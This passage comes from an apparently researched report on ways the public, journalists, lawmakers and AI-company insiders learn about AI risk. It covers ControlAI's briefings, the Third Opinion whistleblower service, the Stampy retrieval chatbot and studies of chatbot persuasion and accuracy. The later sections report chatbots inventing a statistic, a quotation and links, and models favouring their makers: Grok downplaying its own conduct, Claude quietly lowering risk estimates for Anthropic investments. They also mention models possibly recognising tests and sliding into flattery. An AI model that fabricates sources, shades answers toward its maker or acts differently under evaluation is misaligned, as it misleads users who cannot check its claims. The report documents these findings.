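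One defence of ControlAI's one-sided briefings is that AI companies have far more access to government. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and late 2025. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. But the companies mostly met ministers, while ControlAI mostly met ordinary members of both houses, so any one politician may not have heard both sides equally.

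The work has spread to other countries. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, puts the total in March 2026 at 279 lawmakers, plus more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, and says that ControlAI has one employee each in Canada and Germany. It has also moved from informing lawmakers to writing laws. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it drew up a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament. Such bills rarely become law. By July, Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, was leading a push with ControlAI to have AI recognised as a threat to national security, as Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

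One reader of ControlAI's accounts wrote that if a small group can influence officials by warning them, lobbyists who have something to offer should be able to influence more of them. That is a reason to want briefings from people who ask for nothing in return.

### A confidential service for insiders

Someone at an AI company may see something worrying and not know whether it is serious. Colleagues may be afraid to discuss it, and writing to an outside expert could reveal who is asking. In December 2024 OAISIS (2024), a non-profit that has since become the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), opened a free service called Third Opinion for people in this position. Its founders had spoken to more than 50 people in the field over the previous year, according to the post *Launching Third Opinion*.

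AIWI's *Third Opinion* page explains the process through an invented employee called Tom. His company does not publish the results of its safety tests, and he wonders if he is overreacting. He uses Tor, software that hides where a user is connecting from, to ask whether his company should publish them. Two days later he logs in again and arranges an anonymous call with the staff. Together they turn his question into a more useful one about when a lab should publish its tests and what other leading labs have done. Tom suggests two researchers and the staff add a third. All three must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question. Tom gets their answers about three weeks later and can then send follow-up questions.

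Third Opinion is the closest of these channels to the clearinghouse Vaniver imagined. Its staff improve each question before choosing anyone to answer it, and the experts must have no significant ties to the asker's employer. AIWI recruits experts for each question instead of keeping a fixed roster. This suits rare questions, which nobody on even a large roster might be able to answer, but it also means an answer can take weeks.

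Because Tom must not include confidential information, the experts can tell him what a responsible lab would do, but he has to judge for himself whether his own lab is behaving responsibly. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the answer will be correct. It doesn't keep email addresses, so he has to keep logging in to check for replies. A court could also force it to hand over a conversation it hasn't yet deleted.

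Journalists and lawyers who work with insiders can also use the service, for instance to check whether a source's claim makes technical sense. A reporter with a deadline the next day could not wait three weeks for an answer.

AIWI does not appear to have published how many people have used Third Opinion. Some demand seems to exist, since 16 of the 30 anonymous disclosures AIWI selected for *Anonymous Sources*, all made between March 2025 and February 2026, concerned AI safety. But those people had already decided to speak up, whereas Third Opinion is for people who are still unsure. AIWI's list of press coverage suggests that the organisation was active in early 2026, but it is unclear whether Third Opinion still takes questions.

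### Who is still left out

All these channels are free for people asking questions, but they differ in whom they serve, how long people wait and whose interests the person answering may have in mind.

| Channel | Reach | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press office | Any journalist | No published response times | Experts usually share the organisation's aims |
| University list | Any journalist | No published response times | Usually no campaign, but only the university's own staff |
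| Reporter's own contacts | Journalists who already cover AI | Often the same day | Depends on whom the reporter knows |
| AI Safety Quest | Mostly people who want to join the field | Depends on volunteers | Volunteers usually care about the cause |
| Local groups | People nearby | Immediate for simple questions | Some inform, others campaign |
| ControlAI | Lawmakers in at least four countries | ControlAI contacts them first | Campaigns for a ban on superintelligence |
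| Third Opinion | Insiders at AI companies | Up to several weeks | Experts with no ties to the asker's employer |

Third Opinion is the most independent of these channels and the slowest, partly because finding an unconnected expert takes time. ControlAI reaches lawmakers who would never have asked, but it chooses the subject and wants their support. A small clearinghouse could combine some of these strengths by keeping a roster of experts it had already checked for conflicts of interest. It would then handle an ordinary question in hours instead of weeks.

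Reporters outside the big newsrooms can write to the same press offices as everyone else, but they have fewer contacts of their own and less chance of a year's training. Members of a state legislature or town council may never hear from ControlAI. A nurse with questions about AI risk is worse off than either group. She is not a journalist, a lawmaker or an AI engineer, and she does not want to change careers, so she has nobody to call unless a local group has a booth near her.

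People who do not read English have even less help. *Volunteer projects* includes a plan to translate important documents on AI safety for readers in Germany, France, Japan and Korea. In spring 2026, the plan still needed someone to run it.

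## Written answers and chatbots

The nurse with nobody to call can still type her question into a website. An answer bank is a collection of answers that people write once and many others read, so serving another reader takes almost no extra work. A chatbot can write a new answer to any question, in many languages. If either is good enough, she may not need a clearinghouse to find her a person.

### Common questions and rare ones

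People ask a few questions about AI risk again and again, and a great many others hardly ever. Words behave in a similar way. According to Zipf's law, a rough rule, the second most common word in a language turns up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If questions follow the same rule, and writers answer the most common ones first, the share of questions that m answers cover is about

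C = (ln m + 0.58)/(ln K + 0.58)

Here K is the number of different questions people ask, and ln is the natural logarithm. If K is 100,000, the shares are:

| Answers written | Share of questions covered |
|---|---|
| 280 | 51% |
| 560 | 57% |
| 5,000 | 75% |
| 30,000 | 90% |

The first 280 answers cover half the questions, and the next 280 add only six percentage points. K is a guess, and real questions may not follow the rule closely, but this estimate suggests that a few hundred written answers could not settle 90% of questions, the share assumed earlier for the bottom level of a knowledge hierarchy.

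A chatbot suits rare questions because nobody has to foresee them. But nobody checks its answer before the asker reads it, whereas an editor can spend a day on a page that thousands of people will read. AISafety.info's *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI* proposes that people write the answers to common questions and a chatbot handle the "long tail" of uncommon ones.

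### From Discord bot to website

AISafety.info began as Stampy, a bot on Rob Miles's Discord server. The bot was named after a thought experiment about a machine that collects stamps regardless of the consequences. Miles's volunteers then built a website of questions and answers under the same name, and moved it to its current address after hearing that serious people might dismiss a site called Stampy. *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), slides from that April, shows the bot, the site and an early search tool side by side. It also mentions a $5,000 bounty that a user called ArthurB had offered for a chatbot that could take people quickly through the usual bad arguments about AI alignment.

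When the team announced a "soft launch" in 2023, the site had 280 answers, with hundreds more in draft. Small groups of paid editors had worked on them during two three-month fellowships. AISafety.info had received about $100,000 for such fellowships, including $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, and Lightspeed Grants had offered another $75,000.

Steven Kaas, who led the writers, counted 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days, and another estimate from 2023 was about 20,000 a month. If the $100,000 paid for all 280 answers, each cost about $360. If 15,000 people a month each read one answer, the cost over a year was about 56 cents per reading. That leaves out the volunteers' work, and some visitors must have left without reading anything, but a conversation with a paid expert would still cost far more.

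Visitor numbers do not measure whether people understood what they read. After the launch, a self-described non-expert read the site's introduction. It began by saying that AI systems had grown increasingly capable, and he asked, "Capable of what?" He thought the part about human extinction would lose anyone who did not already know the basics. Someone explaining the same thing in person would have heard his question after one sentence, but the writers heard it only because he posted a comment. They replied that more explanation would also make the page longer.

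### Monthly threads for basic questions

The team also ran the monthly open threads on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Beginners could ask questions without any previous knowledge and without searching for an answer first, and the organisers asked readers to think very carefully before voting a question down. *All AGI Safety questions welcome (especially basic ones)* also advertised the website, and the team used questions and replies from the threads to write new answers for it. These answers addressed questions that people had actually asked, though those people already read the forums.

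The threads could also show readers exactly where two people still disagreed, which the finished answers could not. In an early one, a participant asked why researchers wanted AI to share human values but not those of animals. Several people replied that the hard part was getting an AI to adopt anyone's values at all. The participant did not believe that serving one person would be most of the way to serving eight billion people who disagree. Miles answered that even one person has many conflicting wants, so the problem of conflict is already there. The participant guessed that Miles thought solving the problem for one person would solve more than half of it for everyone, and put his own figure below 20%.

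### How the retrieval chatbot works

AISafety.info's chatbot is a retrieval chatbot, which searches a chosen set of documents and writes its answer from the passages it finds. AISafety.info described the process when it released a prototype:

1. Software collects research papers, books and blog posts about AI alignment and stores them in a database.
2. It cuts the text into chunks of a fixed size.
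3. A language model turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
4. When someone types a question, the system turns that into an embedding too and looks for the chunks closest to it.
5. It puts those chunks into a prompt, together with instructions on how to structure the answer and cite the sources.
6. A second language model writes the answer, with links in the text to the documents the chunks came from.

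Systems of this kind usually measure closeness by the angle between two embeddings:

similarity = (q · d)/(|q| |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a chunk. The result is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. This measures whether a chunk is on the right subject, not whether it is true. Essays for and against the idea that AI will seek power may both score highly for a question about it.

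Readers can check the answer by following the links, but the language model can still misreport a passage or add a claim that appears in none of the linked documents. AISafety.info warned about both errors. Choosing the documents raises the same problem as choosing experts for a roster. A collection of writing about alignment comes mostly from people who think alignment is a serious problem, so even a faithful summary may leave out most sceptics' views.

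*Stampy chatbot usage recordings* provides the most detailed evidence on how people used the chatbot. A reviewer watched screen recordings of visits from June to early August 2024. Many visitors only scrolled and left. Others clicked on a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but few asked a second question. One visitor asked whether AI would kill everyone and got an error message.

A smaller number of outsiders asked their own questions. Someone in São Paulo asked why a superintelligent AI would not simply change its objective. A game programmer in Cape Town asked for advice about a possible move into AI safety. The reviewer considered the answers satisfactory, though one visitor in Iowa had to rephrase a question several times. People also used the chatbot in Spanish and Chinese, apparently successfully, which is encouraging because few of the human services work in languages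 other than English. The recordings included the time of each visit and sometimes the city, so an employee of an AI company with a sensitive question would have been safer using a service like Third Opinion.

The reviewer noticed that a visitor who typed "What is instrumental convergence?" got a generated answer even though a person had already written one. (Instrumental convergence is the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off may be useful to AI systems with very different goals.) The team seems to have fixed this. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, which was online in March 2026, the chatbot now shows the human-written answer and generates one only if none exists. Readers can report bad answers through a form, *Stampy Chatbot Issues*, but it requires an email address, which will put off some of them.

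### An appeal for $40,000

In *Keep Stampy Alive*, an online appeal for $40,000, the team wrote that "Stampy is about to die." The team had cut its monthly spending from about $12,000 to $6,000 and was working with minimal staff. It promised to finish an improved chatbot and a video with Miles, and hoped to translate articles into other languages if it raised more.

The appeal has no date, but it must have started by 15 February 2026, when Stampy's AI Safety Info showed that five supporters had given $375. By 17 May the total was $395, enough to pay for one day at the team's usual rate of spending. Larger donors may have given money by other routes, so the appeal doesn't prove that the project ran out of money. It is unclear whether anyone has kept the answers up to date since the spring. Like AI Safety Support before it, AISafety.info struggled to find donors, even though it took the cheapest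 approach to informing the public.

### A chatbot built to persuade

The AI Safety and Governance Fund, an American non-profit, released a chatbot in 2025. One of its makers said it was meant to be persuasive and to give valid arguments against many different views, whereas AISafety.info wanted a chatbot that could link to sources. Visitors, many of whom arrive through advertisements, give their age and profession and type a question or a reason for doubting that AI will kill everyone. The chatbot replies with arguments that AI will do so. The makers use the personal details to adapt the arguments and to learn which ones persuade which people. They wrote instructions meant to give the language model a deep grasp of why the problem is hard, and they keep these instructions private because someone could alter them to argue for anything.

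Informing and persuading can be hard to tell apart in a single conversation, since a good argument may do both, but they differ in what counts as success. For example, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment in the latest AI Impacts survey is 10%. A chatbot has informed someone if they thought the figure was 1% and now know it is 10%. If their answer goes from 30% to 60% instead, a persuader could count that as progress, even though the person's belief about the figure is less accurate than before.

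One visitor told the chatbot that humanity was playing Russian roulette with five of the six chambers loaded and should stop. He said the chatbot kept trying to convince him that all six were loaded. Since he already agreed that humanity should stop, it might have been more informative to ask why he thought the sixth chamber was empty.

The makers estimated that around a third of the chatbot's responses were "basically perfect", but did not explain how they judged this. They asked users "How helpful was this?" on a scale from 0, "Not at all", to 10, "Completely changed my mind". The average was 4.46 and the median 5. The AI Safety and Governance Fund concluded that users had, on average, moved nearly halfway towards completely changing their minds.

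The rating cannot show whether the chatbot changed users' minds. The question is about helpfulness, but the top of the scale is about changed beliefs, so a 5 could come from someone who found the chatbot fairly useful but didn't change their mind. Some users gave it 0 because they already agreed, which lowered the average. Some AI safety researchers rated it highly, although they presumably had little to change their minds about. Rating was also optional. If one in ten users rated the chatbot and the other nine would have given it 0, the average for all users would be about 0.4. Nobody asked users what they believed beforehand, and there was no control group. A reader suggested using the before-and-after question from the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, and one of the chatbot's makers called it a great idea.

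Another user asked the chatbot about expert opinion and got a figure of 69%, a quotation from a paper and several links. The user looked up the paper and found neither the figure nor the quotation, and every link was dead. The user called the chatbot "a lying propaganda bot". One of its makers read the user's conversations and replied that this was unfair, because the chatbot had also told the user that surveys do not show that most machine-learning researchers give extinction a high probability. The maker added that a notice on the page warned about invented links, and that few users ask about surveys.

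The maker has a point about the word "lying", because the chatbot's general description of the field was fair and went against the case it was making. But the user was right about what matters most to someone asking a question. A person who cannot judge an argument about superintelligence can still check a number, and this number was false. A retrieval chatbot would have been less likely to invent the paper's contents, because it would have drawn on passages from real documents.

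### How people use general chatbots

Most people will never visit either site, but many already use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that by July 2025, 700 million users were sending about 18 billion messages a week. Nobody seems to have published what share of these concerned AI risk. If only one in a million did, ChatGPT was receiving 18,000 messages about AI risk a week, while Vaniver imagined ten thousand interview requests in total.

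Research on politics gives better evidence of whether people ask chatbots about serious public issues. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13% of eligible British voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote around the 2024 election. In their experiments, people who discussed political issues with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who searched the internet.

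Other evidence on accuracy is less reassuring. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists from 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers that popular chatbots gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources. Newer models probably do better, and the arguments about AI risk change more slowly than the news. But some questions about AI risk are about the news, such as what happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

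The best evidence on AI risk itself comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Kauk put the extinction question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times at each reasoning setting a model offered. He asked for a probability, a range and the most likely cause.

| | 1,321 AI researchers | 241 language models |
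|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models' median is reasonable, and happens to equal the median in AI Impacts' newer survey. But the models agree so closely that a person who asked five chatbots would probably hear five similar figures and conclude that the matter was nearly settled, although the researchers disagree enormously. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people. Goldman's point about experts who repeat one another also applies, because the models have learned from much of the same text. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

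People who use cheap models may also get a lower figure. The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Price is only a rough guide to ability, so this does not show that more capable models give higher estimates. Kauk also required a single number in a fixed format. In an ordinary conversation, the same chatbot might describe the disagreement well, especially if asked to.

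### How well chatbots persuade

A chatbot's errors matter more if people believe them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI systems and humans persuade people, in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

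The AI systems still changed people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, 5.9 more than professional fundraisers, and 8.2 more than ordinary people recruited online. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. They concluded that the AI systems probably persuaded people by giving them more information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Checking 37 claims at three minutes each would take almost two hours.

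The participants were poor at noticing errors. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. An asker therefore cannot judge an answer's accuracy by how convinced they feel or how much they seem to have learned.

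These results don't show that ChatGPT would convince the nurse that AI could cause extinction. The topics did not include AI risk, and the AI systems were instructed to persuade, unlike a chatbot answering an ordinary question. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The persuaders were all strangers, and people may respond differently to someone they know and trust. The mothers' group talks every week, so it may shape a member's view of AI more than one impressive conversation does.

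### Companies' products and companies' risks

A chatbot that answers questions about AI risk is usually made by a company that creates some of that risk. This raises the worry that its answers will be biased, as a tobacco company's helpline might be about cancer. Whether the worry is justified depends partly on what the person wants to know.

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other AI models scored how favourable each answer was. A simplified version of their measure is

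θ = (a − b) − (c − d)

Here a is the average score when a company's models discuss its own bad news, and b is their average for other companies' bad news. The averages for other companies' models on the same two groups of stories are c and d. Subtracting c − d adjusts for the fact that one company's scandals may be milder than another's. If every score runs from 0 to 1, a θ of zero means no favouritism.

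The estimates were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of favouritism. In one of the most extreme answers, xAI's Grok 4.3 discussed a report that Grok had looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. The answer described the behaviour as a passing quirk and praised xAI's transparency. Most answers were much less partial, and a user would be unlikely to notice the bias in a single conversation. For the four companies with a clear effect, the newest models were the least partial. They may have improved, or been better at recognising a test.

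*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in a more practical setting. A user considering an investment asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability if the investment was in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than if it was in OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest, but rarely that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias, and a Gemini model was slightly biased against Google. Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results are not a fair ranking of companies.

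Tests that query a model directly can also miss changes that a company makes in its public app. *Relative Bias* (2025) compared answers to ten sensitive questions about Meta. Meta's own chatbot gave clearly different answers from other models, but the open version of Llama 4, the model behind the chatbot, did not. Ten questions is a very small sample, but the result could help explain why Finke and Casper found nothing unusual in Meta's models.

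None of these studies shows that companies have taught their chatbots to deny the danger of extinction. In Kauk's study, American companies' products gave estimates close to 10%, which would be surprising if they had. The objection is stronger for questions about a particular company's conduct. A reporter who asks ChatGPT how badly OpenAI handled the attack on Hugging Face should also ask another company's chatbot, and preferably a person. The reporter could also compare the answer with the company's published commitments. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) made a similar comparison for Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek.

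A charity's chatbot can still favour the company that made its underlying model. In 2024 AISafety.info's chatbot ran on Anthropic's Claude, and when a visitor asked whether Anthropic worked with the Stampy team, it replied that it did not know. Retrieved passages limit how far the answers can favour the model's maker, but the model still affects which passages are emphasised.

### One question, answered three ways

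Suppose the nurse asks how likely AI is to kill everyone. A written answer from 2024 could have given her the 5% median from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, explained the main arguments and linked to people who reject them. An editor would have checked it, and a mistake found by one reader could have been corrected for every later reader. But the median in the newer survey is 10%, so the page would now be out of date unless someone was still paid, or willing, to revise it. She also cannot ask a follow-up question, such as whether "disempowerment" means that people die.

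A chatbot can answer that in her first language and compare the 10% with risks she explains to patients. She can ask as many follow-up questions as she likes without feeling foolish. To guard against false agreement and invented sources, she should ask how far experts disagree and open at least one of the links.

The student next door might remember the survey less accurately than either, but he can ask why she wants to know. A member of the AISafety.info team wrote that the team had not managed to get its chatbot to act curious in this way. It tended to explain things before finding out what the user thought, and chatbots pushed the other way often start agreeing with whatever the user says. The student can also introduce her to a friend who teaches computing, and bring the subject up again when he sees her next month.

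Stored answers and chatbots reduce the need for a clearinghouse to explain facts and arguments, leaving it with fewer but harder requests. If they satisfied 95% of Vaniver's ten thousand askers, 500 people would still each want half an hour with an expert. Twenty volunteers could handle those conversations in less than 13 hours each. Journalists would make up a large part of the remaining demand, because a reporter on deadline who needs an independent expert's comment on OpenAI cannot use a quote from ChatGPT instead.
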